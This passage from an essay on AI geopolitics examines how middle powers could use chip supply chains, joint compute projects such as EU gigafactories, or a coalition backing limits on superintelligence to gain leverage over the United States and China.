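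Some countries can bargain because they make something the leaders need. The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan has TSMC, South Korea makes most of the high-bandwidth memory, and Japan supplies chemicals for chip-making. If the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, about 70% of it is less than a year old. At that rate, a country that stopped supplying a rival would sharply slow the rival's expansion within a year, though it couldn't disable the chips already installed.

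The bigger difficulty is that a superpower can retaliate against its suppliers. ASML's most advanced machines use light sources made in California, and Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military protection. When the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia in 2025, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories. European carmakers ran short of parts, and the Dutch suspended their order within two months. Supply-chain threats work better for modest demands, such as inspection rights, than for stopping a superpower's main technology project.

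Joint projects would give middle powers AI of their own. The EU plans up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If each chip equals two H100s, the five together would have about one seventy-fourth of America's current computing power. By the formula used earlier for China, a project with that much computing power would trail American models by about 20 months, or less if it trained its models on the American models' answers. Models that far behind could still run public services and reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, but they would not protect against a country that had gained a decisive advantage through recursive self-improvement.

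The remaining option is a coalition of countries that support limits on superintelligence. Countries without a leading developer lose little by banning it at home, and they could write the inspection rules before the United States and China are ready to negotiate. But the coalition may attract only countries that had nothing to give up. Similarly, no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which came into force in 2021. An AI coalition would have more influence if it included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea and offered chips and chipmaking equipment on better terms to countries that accepted inspection. Those three governments would be risking their trade and alliances, and none has proposed such an arrangement.
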